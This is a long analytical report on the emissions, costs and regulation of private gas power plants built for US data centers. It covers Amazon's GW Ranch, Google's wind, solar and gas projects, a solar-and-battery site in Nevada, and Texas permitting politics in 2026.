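Together the plants would emit about 28 million metric tons a year when complete. That total could still understate GW Ranch's emissions. Bird and colleagues use an average of 0.66 short tons per MWh for simple-cycle turbines. At that rate, GW Ranch would emit 29 million short tons (about 26 million metric tons) a year even at 5 GW. The permit's lower rate is plausible because very large turbines are more efficient than small ones, but large turbines lose some of that advantage when they run below full output.

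Several news reports have said GW Ranch could be the largest single source of greenhouse gases in the country. Webb compares its 33 million tons with the more than 20 million emitted in 2024 by the James H. Miller Jr. coal plant in Alabama, the dirtiest US power plant. However, the GW Ranch figure is a permit limit, while Miller's is its actual emissions. At a steady 5 GW, GW Ranch would emit about as much as Miller, and at 80% of that load it would emit less. It would still be a very large new source, though it would produce far more electricity than the coal plant for the same emissions.

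### The national estimate and how far it can move

The same method works for the whole country:

Emissions = capacity × hours in a year × share of time running × emissions per MWh

Day and Chediak applied it to the 126 GW of on-site gas plants that BloombergNEF tracks. They assumed that the plants would run at 60% of capacity, an industry average, and got 318 million metric tons a year. Dividing by the electricity produced gives the rate:

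126,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.60 = 662 million MWh

318 million tons ÷ 662 million MWh = 0.48 metric tons per MWh

US power plants emitted 1,485 million metric tons in 2025, so the increase would be 21%. If the new plants ran all the time, the increase would be about 36%.

Bird and colleagues reached a much larger total, 662 million short tons, or about 600 million metric tons. They covered 143 GW and assumed that plants would run all year. At 60% use, the same plants would emit about 360 million metric tons. Their emissions rate also works out at 0.48 metric tons per MWh, which is reassuring because the methods differed. Bird and colleagues took emissions from permit documents where these existed and estimated the rest by machine type, whereas Day and Chediak used one rate for every plant.

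A 60% capacity factor is a sensible assumption for private plants, even though data centers run around the clock. A plant with 36–53% more capacity than its peak load, like Williams's plants in Ohio, would average 65–74% of its nameplate capacity if the load stayed at its peak, and 52–66% if the load averaged 80–90% of its peak.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The rates for different machines are Bird and colleagues' figures converted to metric tons.

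| Change to the calculation | Million metric tons a year |
|---|---|
| No change: 126 GW, 60% use, 0.48 tons per MWh | 318 |
| Plants run at 50% of capacity | 265 |
| Plants run at 75% | 397 |
| Plants run at 100% | 530 |
| All are combined-cycle plants (0.39 tons per MWh) | 258 |
| All are piston engines (0.44) | 291 |
| All are simple-cycle turbines (0.60) | 397 |
| Developers build half the capacity | 159 |
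| Developers build a quarter | 80 |

The share of plants that developers build matters most and is the hardest to predict. Mark Daly of BloombergNEF said in Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand* that labor, equipment and public opposition make the United States a very hard place to build data centers. Most new projects also come from developers who have never built a data center. If developers complete 20–25% of the plants, as Thomas expects, those plants would emit 64–80 million metric tons a year, or 4–5% of the power sector's emissions.

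Cleanview counted 20.7 GW of plants as running or under construction in November, which is a firmer basis for estimating emissions than any forecast. At the same rates, these plants would emit about 52 million metric tons a year.

AFP's estimate of more than 200 million tons a year uses Cleanview's earlier count of 97 GW. AFP called its assumptions very conservative. Its assumption about running time is, because 97 GW of plants would emit 200 million tons a year running at 49% of capacity. But the estimate also depends on developers building nearly everything they have announced. If they built a quarter of the 97 GW and ran it at 60% of capacity, emissions would be about 61 million tons a year.

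### Would grid power be cleaner?

Power plants on the grid also emit carbon dioxide, so the climate effect of a private gas plant is its emissions minus those the grid would have produced in supplying the same data center. Counting only the plant's total emissions would make a gas plant that replaced coal power look as harmful as one that replaced solar power.

Nobody can observe what the grid would have done. Its average emissions are a poor benchmark because a new data center does not draw equally on every existing plant. Nuclear reactors and wind farms already produce as much as they can, so the extra demand at first makes gas and coal plants run more. Over several years, the demand also leads companies to build new power plants, which determine most of the long-term effect.

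The next table shows five ways the grid could supply the 662 million MWh from Day and Chediak's calculation. The average rate is the power sector's emissions divided by about 4.4 billion MWh of yearly generation, and the coal rate is a round figure.

| What would supply the data centers instead | Metric tons per MWh | Effect of using private gas plants (million metric tons a year) |
|---|---|---|
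| New wind and solar only | 0 | 318 more |
| Three quarters new wind and solar, one quarter new combined-cycle gas | 0.10 | About 250 more |
| The average US mix | 0.34 | About 90 more |
| New combined-cycle gas plants | 0.39 | About 60 more |
| Existing coal plants running more | 1.0 | About 340 less |

Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) shows why forecasters cannot pick just one row. In its modeling for 2035, wind and solar make up most of the new capacity if market conditions favor them. If gas is cheap and clean equipment is expensive, companies build mostly gas plants and emissions rise. Private plants would do much more harm in the case where most new capacity is wind and solar.

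Texas looks closer to the first. Its grid is adding wind, solar and battery power, which is why Luke Metzger of the advocacy group Environment Texas objects to data centers building their own gas plants. But the grid still uses gas on windless nights, and data centers run through the night.

The comparison also assumes that the grid could serve the data center. BloombergNEF forecasts that US data centers will need as much as 194 GW in 2035, more than it expects the grid to accommodate, according to Canary Media's *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won't fix the problem*. For some projects, the alternative to a private plant is a long wait or no data center. If a plant lets a campus open three years early, all its emissions in those years are extra, unless the company would have done the same computing somewhere else. This matters most for bridge power, because a plant that becomes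 a backup once the grid connection arrives produces most of its emissions before then.

Data centers and cryptocurrency mining could raise the power sector's carbon dioxide emissions by 13–28% by 2030, according to modeling published in *Environmental Research Letters* and cited by ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers. Day and Chediak's 21% falls inside that range, but they count only private gas plants, including many that may open after 2030, while the modeling covers growth in all data centers and cryptocurrency mining. Adding the two estimates would probably count some emissions twice.

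### Methane from wells and pipelines

Natural gas is mostly methane, and some of it escapes between the well and the power plant. A ton of methane warms the planet about 28 times as much as a ton of carbon dioxide over a century, and about 80 times as much over 20 years. Air permits leave out almost all of this leakage because they cover only what the plant itself releases. Kilby's original application lists 317 tons of methane a year, which adds less than 0.1% to the plant's 11.5 million tons of carbon dioxide.

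The effect of leaks is easy to estimate for any given leak rate. Burning a ton of methane produces 2.75 tons of carbon dioxide, so if an amount equal to 1% of the gas burned leaks on the way:

Over 100 years: 0.01 × 28 ÷ 2.75 = 10% more warming

Over 20 years: 0.01 × 80 ÷ 2.75 = 29% more warming

For GW Ranch at 5 GW, each 1% of gas leakage would equal about 2 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, measured by warming over 100 years. For all 126 GW of planned plants at 60% use, each 1% of leakage would equal about 32 million tons a year. At a 3% leak rate, gas power would cause nearly twice as much warming over 20 years as its carbon dioxide alone.

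The Environmental Integrity Project's *A Pollution Footprint the Size of Texas* (2025) allows for much less leakage. It attributes 5 million of the 115 million metric tons of emissions from 130 proposed Texas gas projects to producing, processing and transporting the gas. Even if all 5 million tons were methane, the leak rate would be below 0.5%. If the fields that supply these plants leak more than that, the 115 million ton total is too low.

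Methane leakage also affects the comparison with the grid. Wind and solar farms use no gas, so replacing them with a private gas plant adds all of the plant's leakage as well as its carbon dioxide. A combined-cycle plant on the grid would cause about a fifth less leakage per megawatt-hour than the private plant, because it burns less gas.

Oil wells in West Texas produce gas as a by-product, and some producers burn it off when they cannot ship it. A power plant that used this gas would add little carbon dioxide. But GW Ranch would need about a billion cubic feet of gas a day to run at 5 GW, and it could not depend on surplus gas for that supply.

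### The companies' climate pledges

Amazon has pledged to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040, removing or offsetting whatever it still emits. In 2020, Microsoft set a goal of removing more carbon than it emits by 2030. Spokespeople for both companies told Day and Chediak that these goals had not changed.

The plants will make the companies' climate goals harder to meet. If GW Ranch reached 5 GW in 2031 and ran steadily through 2039, it would emit about 177 million metric tons before Amazon's deadline. Amazon's pledge to reach net zero by 2040 does not limit these earlier emissions, which would remain in the atmosphere. Thomas notes that Amazon's emissions were already rising quickly. Microsoft has less time, since Kilby is due to start in 2028, two years before the company's deadline, and a 20-year contract would run until 2048.

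Both companies point to the clean power they have already bought. Amazon says it has enabled 10 GW of carbon-free projects in Texas since 2010, and Microsoft has contracts for 4.7 GW of renewable power there. Wind and solar farms produce perhaps a third of their full capacity on average, so Amazon's projects would generate about 29 million MWh a year, while GW Ranch would use 44 million MWh at a steady 5 GW. Microsoft's contracts would cover a little over three quarters of a steady 2 GW load. The companies bought this power for data centers they already run, so it cannot also offset the emissions from new ones.

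New clean energy purchases could offset emissions from the gas plants if they lead to wind or solar farms that would not otherwise exist. Such farms let gas and coal plants on the grid run less, which benefits the climate wherever it happens. Rhodium Group also expects corporate clean energy commitments to offset some of the growth in emissions. But to match a steady 5 GW, Amazon would need about 15 GW of additional wind and solar farms, one and a half times as much as it has enabled in Texas in 16 years.

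Critics doubt that the companies will make up the difference. Metzger told Webb that for technology companies "speed to power trumps everything else", and that the Trump administration has made it easier to abandon climate goals. Drew Wilkinson, a former Microsoft employee who organized colleagues to push for stronger climate policies, told Day and Chediak that few of them had expected the companies that set the standard for corporate climate action to build new fossil fuel plants so quickly.

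Amazon can still limit GW Ranch's emissions because Pacifico hasn't built most of the plant yet. If a grid connection became available after the first 1 GW was built, the company could leave the rest unbuilt and keep the turbines as backup. Running 1 GW instead of 5 GW would avoid nearly 16 million metric tons of emissions a year at the plant, about 19 times as much as the planned solar panels would avoid. The grid power that replaced it would also produce emissions.

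## Google's data centers and a solar-powered site in Nevada: can power come quickly without gas?

Google has tried harder than the other large cloud companies to open data centers quickly without gas. In February 2026, when Amazon and Meta were defending their gas plants as the fastest way to get power, Google was planning an 850 MW data center in Texas beside new wind and solar farms. By June, plans for three of its other campuses included gas plants. The first large wind and solar sites are not due to open until 2027 and 2028, so the approach has not yet been shown to work on time.

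The approach depends on sharing a grid connection that a power company has already waited to get. Solar panels and batteries can also supply most of a data center's power with little power from the grid, but for a 1 GW site they would cover at least 35 square miles.

### Sharing a power plant's grid connection

Wind and solar farms wait years for grid connections too. Once a farm is connected, its lines and transformers have spare capacity whenever the wind or sun is weak. A data center next door can use the farm's power when there is enough and draw from the grid through the same connection when there isn't. A recent rule change in Texas lets a data center do this without joining the queue for large loads, according to Cleanview's *Google Is Proving You Don't Need On-Site Gas*, published in February 2026.

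In a December 2025 filing, Cleanview found that the power developer AES planned to connect an 850 MW data center, which turned out to be Google's, to a West Texas project with 600 MW of solar and 945 MW of wind. AES expects the wind farm to open in August 2027. Cleanview concludes that Google can build the data center in 18 months, instead of waiting five years or more, and run it almost entirely on power generated next door.

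Both claims are too generous. If the panels average 28% of their capacity and the wind turbines 40%, the farms will produce:

(600 MW × 0.28) + (945 MW × 0.40) = 546 MW

That is 64% of 850 MW, so at full load the data center would need the grid for at least a third of its electricity. The 18 months also don't include the years AES spent getting its grid connection. Other developers can copy the method only where a power company already has, or will soon get, a large grid connection at a site that suits a data center.

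In *Google's Data Center Power Strategy in the Era of AI*, Thomas describes a similar project by Intersect, a developer Google has since bought. Together, the sites should bring nearly 2 GW of data centers online in 2027 and 2028 without entering the large-load queue.

The AES filing, as Cleanview describes it, includes no batteries, but some of Google's other projects do. EEPower reported that Google plans a data center in Haskell County, Texas, with 640 MW of solar and 1.3 GWh of batteries. The batteries could replace the panels' full output for about two hours, which helps in the early evening but not through the night.

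Google's *A new approach to data center and clean energy growth*, which announced its partnership with Intersect, says that a data center opening alongside its own clean power would start sooner and make the grid more reliable. Google also says that building beside a power plant reduces the need for new infrastructure and makes better use of the existing grid.

### Using less when the grid is short

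A shared connection does not add power to the grid when supply is tightest. If a data center takes the output of a plant that used to supply everyone, other customers have less. Regulators can address this with a flexible connection, which requires the data center to cut its demand when the grid operator tells it to.

In May 2026, Texas regulators approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County and a 760 MW data center. If both ran at full capacity, the plant would have only 339 MW left for the grid. Holbrook and colleagues report that the two such arrangements approved by then came with the same condition. Within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT, the data center must reduce its consumption or switch to backup power, and the power plant must send its full output to the grid.

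ERCOT also has a category for sites that agree to a fixed limit on the power they draw from the grid. Their own generators have to cover the rest, so the utility can build a smaller connection.

Operators can meet such an instruction by pausing training runs, moving work to another data center, or running on batteries or diesel generators. Even a complete shutdown would cost far less than waiting. If Google had to turn off all 850 MW for 100 hours a year, it would lose 1.1% of the year's computing, worth about $97–116 million at the cloud rental rates used earlier ($10–12 million per megawatt a year). A year's delay would cost $8.5–10.2 billion in revenue. The main risk for an operator is that cuts might be needed far more often than it expected. Diesel backup would also cause air pollution.

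Google can also pay other customers to free up capacity on the grid. It has signed a three-year agreement with Voltus to use distributed energy resources in PJM's territory. Voltus runs "virtual power plants", which are groups of batteries, generators and flexible customers that one company coordinates as if they were a single plant.

According to Google, its new data center in Minnesota will draw power from the grid. Google says its agreement with the utility Xcel Energy will add 1,400 MW of wind, 200 MW of solar and 300 MW of iron-air batteries. These batteries are designed to run for about 100 hours, so they could store roughly 30 GWh, enough to supply a 300 MW site through several calm, cloudy days. Google will also put $50 million into a program that places smaller batteries around Xcel's network.

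### The gas turbines in Armstrong County

Google's plans already included gas when Cleanview wrote about the company's gas-free approach. In October 2025, Google agreed to buy most of the power from a 400 MW gas plant in Decatur, Illinois, which should open in late 2029 and start capturing about 90% of its carbon dioxide in early 2030. Google will receive that power through the grid. The plans in Armstrong County, Texas, depart further from the gas-free approach because they include an off-grid plant without carbon capture.

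Crusoe developed the Armstrong County campus, called Goodnight, and started building in May 2025, six months before Google announced that it would use the site. In January 2026 Crusoe applied for a permit for 933 MW of aeroderivative turbines. Cleanview's *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* (2026) reports that, according to the application, buildings 1 to 4 use the grid, while buildings 5 and 6 would run only on the gas plant. The turbines would also back up building 4 "to reduce the load on the utility grid", which suggests that the utility could not supply the whole campus.

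More recent figures support this conclusion. *Google's Goodnight Data Centers* (Trinetti, 2026) reports that the campus has approval to draw 525 MW from the grid but is designed for about 1 GW of computing. The gas plant would therefore have to supply around 500 MW of computing, plus cooling, and the rest of its 933 MW would be spare capacity. The site's grid load is offset on paper against a neighboring 265.5 MW wind farm. Trinetti adds that ERCOT can curtail the load when the grid is short of power, so the campus combines a flexible connection with a gas plant. Cleanview's *Crusoe Goodnight Campus* places the site in the Southwest Power Pool instead of ERCOT, but Crusoe's application to Texas regulators to pair the load with the wind farm fits Trinetti's account better.

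Holbrook and colleagues wrote prematurely in September that Google "is deploying" the turbines. Later that month Trinetti still described the plant as proposed, with its permit and water supply unresolved. Satellite images from February showed no turbines on the site. In spring Google told Cleanview that it had not signed a contract for the plant's power, though someone familiar with the talks said they were continuing. But Crusoe's project has firm pipeline capacity from December 2026, a more serious commitment than an application.

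Google has not explained the Armstrong plant the way it has explained its clean projects. Amanda Peterson Corio, its head of data center energy, said in November 2025 that the company generally prefers grid connections and considers on-site generation where the rules allow it, while working toward an eventual connection. Buildings 5 and 6 would fit that policy only if they join the grid later.

### The Wyoming plant that is not behind the meter

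Google's project near Cheyenne, Wyoming, is larger and its contracts are further along. Crusoe and the pipeline company Tallgrass announced the campus in July 2025. The research outlet Measured AI reported that Google became worried about the project's cost and timetable and replaced Crusoe as the developer in June 2026. Crusoe has confirmed the sale. In *Investing in Wyoming's infrastructure, energy and workforce*, published on November 5, Walter (2026) put Google's investment at $17 billion and promised carbon capture.

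The permanent gas plant will have two large Mitsubishi combined-cycle units. They have a nameplate capacity of 1.33 GW but can produce only about 1.16 GW in the thin air at 6,200 feet. Smaller turbines will supply the first buildings and later serve as backup. The project also has fuel cells. *AEP to invest $4bn in 702MW fuel cell project for Google* (Mishra, 2026) reports that American Electric Power (AEP) will spend about $4 billion on them and that Google has agreed to buy their power for 20 years.

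The air permit application described this as a behind-the-meter plant, as did Cleanview's *Project Jade*, which listed the plant under an earlier name. But according to a filing with FERC, Tallgrass will own the turbines and AEP the fuel cells, and both will sell all their output to the local utility, Black Hills, which will resell it to Google. The power will therefore pass through Google's meter like any other utility purchase.

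The arrangement makes sense because the utility is so small. Its demand has never exceeded 439 MW, and the campus could need 1.8 GW. The existing system could not have supplied that much power under any connection agreement, so somebody had to build new plants, but Google did not have to leave the grid to get them.

Google and Black Hills signed their long-term agreements in October 2026. The agreements run through 2048 and require about 2.7 GW of power resources, with demand rising between 2027 and 2030 (Enerdata, *Black Hills signs deal with Google to supply 2.7 GW*, 2026). Black Hills will invest $1.8 billion of its own money in gas generation (Pattanaik, *Black Hills to invest $1.8bn in gas power for Google data centre*, 2026). The Bloom fuel cells in Google's 20-year, 702 MW purchase contract should reach full capacity by the end of 2028 (ServerNews, *Google заключила 20-летний договор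 на закупку 702 МВт энергии топливных элементов Bloom*, 2026).

Gas has not made this project especially quick. Crusoe wanted to power the first buildings by the second quarter of 2027, but in August 2026 Black Hills was planning for early 2028. That would be about two and a half years after the announcement, a year longer than the schedule Cleanview gave for Google's wind and solar site.

The Wyoming plant's permit allows it to emit up to 10.4 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, so its climate effect depends heavily on how much the capture system removes. Tallgrass already stores carbon dioxide underground in the same county, which eliminates one common obstacle to carbon capture. Telecompaper's *Google plans first data centre in Wyoming with carbon capture system* reports that Google has promised to pay for all the energy the site uses.

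### Why Google added gas

Crusoe began both the Armstrong and Cheyenne campuses, and Google took them over after much of the power planning was done. A buyer that wants computing soon may accept a gas plant it would not have proposed, so Google's gas projects do not show that its earlier approach failed.

A third Texas project is better evidence of a change of mind because it comes from Google's own subsidiary, Intersect. In June 2026, the two companies started building a data center in Gray and Roberts Counties with more than 1 GW of wind, solar and batteries, and an on-site gas plant, according to Power Magazine's *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle*. Intersect says clean energy will supply most of the site's power from the first day, and gas will supply a minority "to ensure reliable operations". Google evidently doubts that wind,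 solar, batteries and the grid will be enough at every site.

Google is also helping to finance gas elsewhere. Holbrook and colleagues report that it is providing a financial guarantee for Anthropic's main Texas campus, which will have more than 1.5 GW of off-grid generation. The scale of Google's plans probably explains much of its support for gas. Thomas counts 63 Google data center projects in 20 states, and most of them cannot be next to a wind farm with a spare grid connection.

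### The solar site in Sparks, Nevada

Crusoe has also built one of the few AI data centers that run mainly on solar power, working with the battery recycler Redwood Materials in Sparks, Nevada. The site has 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. At that rate, it would be unavailable for about 70 hours a year, compared with about six for the US grid at 99.93%.

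The result is hard to interpret because the site has a grid connection. If the 99.2% figure covers power from every source, the computers did worse than they would have on grid power alone, though a new system may have early faults that its operators can fix. If it covers only the solar panels and batteries, the grid may have filled most of the gaps. Seven months is also a short period, so one long fault could account for much of the lost time.

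Some customers could tolerate 70 hours of outages a year, which is 0.8% of the year and about $80–96 million in cloud revenue at a 1 GW site. But a training run can lose more time than the outage lasts, because the operator has to restart it from the last saved copy.

### What a 1 GW version would need

At 28% of capacity, the site's 12 MW of solar panels produce an average of about 3.4 MW, so they cannot run 12 MW of computers around the clock. The batteries could supply that average output for almost 19 hours, which is long enough for any night but not for two days in a row with little sun.

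A steady 1 GW load is about 300 times larger than the Nevada site's, so scaling up that design would take 3.6 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries. Batteries lose some of the energy they store, which raises the panel requirement to about 3.8 GW. If the panels produce two thirds of their yearly average in December, getting through a normal December day would take about 5.7 GW of panels.

At 6 acres per megawatt, a typical figure for large solar farms, the land required is:

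3,800 MW × 6 acres = 22,800 acres, or 36 square miles

5,700 MW × 6 acres = 34,200 acres, or 53 square miles

Amazon's GW Ranch has a little over 8,000 acres for a 5 GW plant and the data centers it will supply. The Cheyenne power plants take up 659 acres.

Used batteries would also be hard to find in these quantities. If each car's pack still held 50 kWh, Sparks would need about 1,300 packs and the large version about 380,000, so a developer would probably buy new batteries. The Haskell County project is a more useful comparison, since a 1 GW off-grid site would need six to nine times its solar capacity and about 15 times its storage.

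### How the cost changes with the share of gas

A gas plant could cover the cloudy days more cheaply than a huge battery. Energy Innovation, a US climate policy think tank, and other groups have modeled mixes of solar, batteries and gas for data centers. Modelers typically use hourly weather data for a site to calculate how often the gas plant would have to run with many different sizes of solar farm and battery. They then choose the cheapest mix for each share of power from gas.

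A much simpler calculation shows what drives the cost. It assumes a steady 1 GW load, solar panels at $1,200 per kW and batteries at $200 per kWh. Every mix of solar, batteries and gas includes 1.2 GW of gas engines, at $1,800 per kW, because several cloudy days could drain the batteries. All the equipment is paid off over 20 years at 8% interest, and running the engines costs $46 per MWh, the estimate used for Shackelford County.

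| Share of power from gas | Solar and batteries | Gas plant ($ per MWh) | Fuel and maintenance ($ per MWh) | Solar and batteries ($ per MWh) | Total ($ per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 25 | 46 | 0 | 71 |
| About 50% | 2 GW and 5 GWh | 25 | 23 | 40 | 88 |
| About 10% | 5 GW and 16 GWh | 25 | 5 | 107 | 137 |

The shares are approximate, and a real model would adjust the equipment to the local weather. The engine price is also low for a complete project. At the $3,400 per kilowatt that Williams now spends, all three totals would rise by about $22, but the differences between them would stay the same.

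Solar saves fuel but doesn't replace the gas plant, so the developer pays for both. Supplying half the power from solar adds $17 per MWh, and would break even if gas rose from $4 to nearly $8 per million Btu. Raising solar's share from half to 90% adds another $49 per MWh, because more of the power has to pass through batteries and more of the summer output is wasted. If panels and batteries both cost a third less, the 50% and 90% solar mixes would cost about $74 and $101 per MWh.

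Replacing the gas that supplies the last 10% of the power is the most expensive step. Two more days of storage would require 48 GWh of batteries, adding about $112 per MWh at the same prices. In the 90% solar mix, the gas plant and its fuel cost $30 per MWh, and the plant can keep running through a week with little sun.

An AI company could afford even the 90% mix. The extra $66 per MWh comes to about $580 million a year, or roughly 5–6% of the revenue a cloud company could earn from 1 GW. Meta already pays a similar premium for its gas plants in Ohio. Cost alone therefore does not explain why developers choose gas, and the objections about land, time and stability deserve more weight.

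### Land, delivery time and stability

Developers can find 36 square miles of flat, sunny land in the Southwest, but rarely in Ohio or Virginia. Weaker winter sun in those two states would also increase the area needed. A large site may include federal land and parcels with many different owners, each requiring its own approval. Adding wind, as AES does in West Texas, helps because turbines often produce power at night and leave most of the ground between them free.

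Solar panels and batteries avoid the queue for gas turbines, and builders can install them in stages. However, a site that keeps a full-sized gas plant as backup still has to buy the engines and secure a fuel supply. Its air permit could be easier to get because the engines would run less. Engines supplying 1 GW all year would emit 966 tons of NOx at 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour, the rate used in the New Mexico permit example. If an enforceable limit held them to a tenth of that output, they would emit about 97 tons, which is below the usual 250-ton threshold for a major source.

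Engineers can solve the problem of electrical stability, but no one has tested the solution at scale at Sparks. Solar panels and batteries provide no inertia, so a large off-grid site would need synchronous condensers or battery electronics designed to set the frequency themselves. However, its batteries would be far bigger than those at a gas plant and could follow the sudden swings in power demand from AI training without wearing out an engine.

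A data center that shares a wind or solar farm's grid connection avoids most of these difficulties, because the grid steadies the frequency and supplies power on dark, windless days. The data center also needs much less storage, but it must be ready to cut its demand when the rest of the grid is short of power too.

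## Texas rules and the federal ratepayer pledge: who pays and who decides

Texas has more planned gas plants for data centers than any other state, largely because gas is close and permits are quick. In 2026 local opposition grew strong enough that Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had courted the industry, paused approvals of data center grid connections in August and environmental permits in September. The state began issuing permits again in mid-November, after Abbott had lost his bid for reelection. The Trump administration has asked technology companies to supply their own power so that households do not pay for it. Private plants spare other customers the cost of new power lines, but they raise demand for gas, and many operators will eventually want the grid as a backup.

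### Why Texas approves plants quickly

A developer in West Texas can often build close to a gas field and needs only a short pipeline, which does not require a FERC certificate if it stays inside the state. Project Jupiter, just across the border in New Mexico, has spent much of 2026 without a legal route for a 17-mile line.

State lawmakers have also favored gas. In 2023 they created a $5 billion fund to finance new gas plants, but not wind or solar farms, and added another $5 billion in 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas*.

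Air permits probably make a bigger difference. Texas has a standard permit with fixed conditions for some types of generator. A developer whose machines meet the conditions registers for the permit, and the state does not review the plant case by case. One filing, for 560 MW of fuel cells that would cost about $2 billion, had a $900 fee and took under four weeks.

Texas can permit gas generators just as quickly. Misae Gas Power applied on December 23, 2025, to install 206 of them, totaling 519 MW, at a data center outside San Antonio. TCEQ, the state's environmental regulator, granted the permit 22 days later, The Texas Tribune reported. Mississippi took almost seven months to permit xAI's permanent plant. Misae's permit allows it to emit 133 tons of particles and 10 tons of formaldehyde a year. The formaldehyde limit is about the major-source threshold for a toxic pollutant.

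Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* describes how some data centers, including OpenAI's campus in Abilene, avoided the long review for major sources by first getting minor permits. Kathryn Guerra, who worked at TCEQ for nearly four years before joining the watchdog group Public Citizen, said the agency grants these permits very quickly and "often without the public knowing".

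A permit issued quickly can still be sound, because two hundred identical engines raise few new engineering questions and the permit still limits their emissions. The neighbors have stronger grounds to complain about time, since Misae's 22 days included Christmas and New Year.

Residents who object in time may still not get a hearing. TCEQ's commissioners denied every request from people around Amarillo to challenge three air permits for Project Matador, against the recommendation of the state's public interest counsel, according to Public Citizen's *TCEQ Dismisses Community Concerns*. In February 2026 the commissioners gave final approval to 90 turbines there. A month later the developer applied to add 5 GW, ACOEL notes.

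### What neighbors and local officials want

The AI startup CloudBurst and the pipeline company Energy Transfer plan a data center with a 1,200 MW gas plant outside New Braunfels, between Austin and San Antonio. Abigail Lindsey, who lives on a wooded property across the street, told Inside Climate News that it would "completely destroy our way of life", meaning the quiet and the dark night skies.

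People in the small town of Blue, east of Austin, raised similar objections to another 1,200 MW plant, which Sandow Lakes Energy proposed mainly for private customers. Hugh Brown, who keeps 153 acres there as a wildlife sanctuary, worries about the roar of the cooling fans, the lights and the air pollution. At a public meeting, he pointed out that Sandow had put the plant at the far edge of its 33,000 acres, near many homes but 20 miles from its own industrial complex. Sandow replied that the plant would sound like "a quiet library" at the property line. Neighbors formally asked TCEQ for a hearing, but the agency issued the permit in October 2025.

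Supporters cite jobs, taxes and a reliable grid. Nathan Bland, who heads the municipal development district in nearby Rockdale, wrote that the plant would support the region's growth. Sandow promises hundreds of temporary construction jobs and dozens of permanent ones. Those are few jobs for a $1.2 billion plant, so the tax revenue is probably worth more to the county. But local governments often waive some of that revenue. Texas cities and counties are giving up $1 billion in local taxes to data centers for minimal job guarantees, according to a headline in The Gilmer Mirror.

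The reliability argument is weaker. Many letters supporting Sandow's plant cited the needs of the public grid, but according to the permit documents, the plant will send the grid only 80 MW of its 1,200 MW, and only until its private customers are ready to use that power.

Counties have little power to stop such projects. Hood County's commissioners twice rejected a moratorium in February 2026 after a state senator warned that they had no legal authority to pass one. Hill County, south of Dallas, passed one in May after hours of hostile testimony. Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) quotes Commissioner Jim Holcomb on the developers: "They're coming faster than we can keep up with." A developer sued for $100 million, and the county withdrew the moratorium a month later. In June, San Marcos became the first Texas city to pass a moratorium.

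The lawsuit probably discouraged other counties more than the senator's warning did, because few rural counties could afford to lose a case of that size. Opponents therefore turned to the state.

### The governor's two pauses

Abbott addressed costs first. On June 10, 2026, he told the Public Utility Commission (PUC), which regulates electricity in Texas, to make data centers fully fund the electric infrastructure they need, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). The PUC's chairman replied in July, listing steps the commission had already taken and requesting that the legislature give it more authority. In September the PUC adopted connection rules softer than its March draft. It dropped the non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to meet deadlines for starting to use their power, DiGangi reported.

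On August 3 Abbott went further and ordered the PUC and ERCOT to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before any of them could move forward. His main reasons were that requests had reached 474 GW, which could endanger the grid, and that the state knew too little about the projects behind them. When the PUC surveyed 377 companies about their water and power use, only 28 replied.

The audit's questions to each developer covered tax breaks, water, ownership, effects on neighbors and power. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) framed the power question as whether data centers were "providing their own power or depending on the ERCOT grid", which treats private generation as a point in a project's favor.

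The August order did not apply to off-grid sites. The Texas Tribune noted at the time that data centers with their own generation could bypass the pause, as could projects in El Paso, which is outside ERCOT's territory. The order gave anyone already considering a private gas plant another reason to build it. ERCOT stopped work on its first batch of connection studies the day of the order. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) advised developers and lenders to check whether their contracts would let the other side withdraw.

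Abbott closed most of that gap on September 21 by telling TCEQ to hold all permits related to data centers until ERCOT finished its review. Off-grid gas plants need air permits too, so the second order also put their approvals on hold. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that Public Citizen and the research group FracTracker Alliance still counted 35 permitting actions in the following weeks. TCEQ then suspended the permits, shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper.

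But the pause does seem to have held for gas plants. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Cleanview, which checks the state's air permit database daily, saw no approvals of gas plants for data centers for almost two months. The permits issued during the pause were probably mostly for construction work.

Critics called the pauses political. Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, called the August order "all hat and no cattle" and wanted a special legislative session. Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's Democratic opponent, pointed out that a pause could last a single day. Cal Jillson, a political scientist quoted in FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*, said Abbott had worked very hard to make Texas the center of the buildout.

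Hinojosa beat Abbott on November 3. Ten days later, Abbott's office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities, and TCEQ resumed its normal reviews, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). ERCOT had not published its findings. Public Citizen called on TCEQ's commissioners to resign, arguing that they were issuing permits without showing communities the results or explaining how they would use them. That criticism is fair, because the findings can hardly improve permits that the state issues before reading them.

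Texas approved about 5 GW of gas plants within a week. One permit lets SpaceX install 35 mobile generators similar to those at its Memphis and Southaven sites. In Texas, the company will have a permit before the generators start running. Data centers in the state now hold permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas power, Thomas reported, including the roughly 5 GW approved that week.

ERCOT has not finished the grid audit. It had answers from 93% of 465 projects by early November, and plans to publish its findings on December 10 and discuss them with the PUC a week later. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* gives no date for new connections, saying only that none would win approval before the November election. Under the August order, a Texas developer in early December can get a permit for a private gas plant but not approval for a new grid connection.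 That makes some sense if the aim was to protect the grid, but it does little for people who live near the plants.

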